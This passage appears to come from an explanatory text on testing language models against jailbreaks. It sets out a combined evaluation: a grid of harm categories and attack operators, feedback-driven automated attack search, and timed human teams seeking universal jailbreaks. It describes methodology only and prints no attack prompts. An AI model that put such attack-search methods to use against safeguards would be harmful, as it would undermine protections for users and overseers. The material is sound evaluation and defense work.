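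Repeated runs require more resources. Even with a complete log, another team can't reproduce an adaptive test exactly, because the target's replies vary. But the team can use the log to re-score the replies with a different judge and check the resources each attacker used.

### A combined test, as an illustration

The different methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The design below is only an illustration, with round numbers for four models:

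| Stage | Same for every model | Budget per model | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening grid | Initial prompts | 4,370 queries | Success rate by cell, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Automated search | Search program, feedback and rule for choosing starting points | 16,000 queries | Success rate of each run's best attack on new requests |
| Human testing | Teams, instructions, rewards and time | 80 hours | Time to a universal jailbreak, or time spent without finding one |

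The screening grid has ten harm categories and eight operators that can each be on or off, which gives 256 combinations of operators. The tester uses only 37 of them: no operator, each operator alone and every pair. Ten prompts for each combination in each category take 3,700 queries. Testing only these combinations shows which pairs work well together and keeps the prompts readable, but it misses attacks that need three or more operators.

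Another 370 queries put one harmless request in each cell, to check whether the model refuses because of the disguise. The last 300 queries retest the 30 highest-scoring cells with new prompts, because some of those cells will have scored high by luck.

The automated search begins from 20 starting points. Ten are the model's own weakest cells, chosen by the same rule for every model. The other ten use techniques from outside the grid, which the tester takes from recent papers or asks a language model to invent. If these do better than the weakest cells, the model's main weakness lies outside the grid.

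Each starting point gets four runs. Three use the model's replies to improve the attack, and the fourth makes the same number of attempts without seeing the replies. Comparing them shows how much of the success comes from feedback. Each run uses 150 queries to search for an attack and 50 to test the best one on new requests. The tester records runs that never got a useful signal as inconclusive rather than as zeros.

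In the human stage, four teams spend 20 hours on each model, following the Latin square. For the first ten hours they don't know the earlier results, so their successes provide an independent check on the grid and the search. Then they receive the best automated attacks and try to improve them. The tester reports these two periods separately.

For four models, this takes about 81,000 queries and 320 hours of team time. The human stage is the most expensive and the least precise. If all four teams fail to break a model in a combined 80 hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is three per 80 hours, or one every 27 hours. The teams would almost certainly break a model that takes seven hours to break on average, but they would fail to break one that takes 70 hours 32 per cent of the time.
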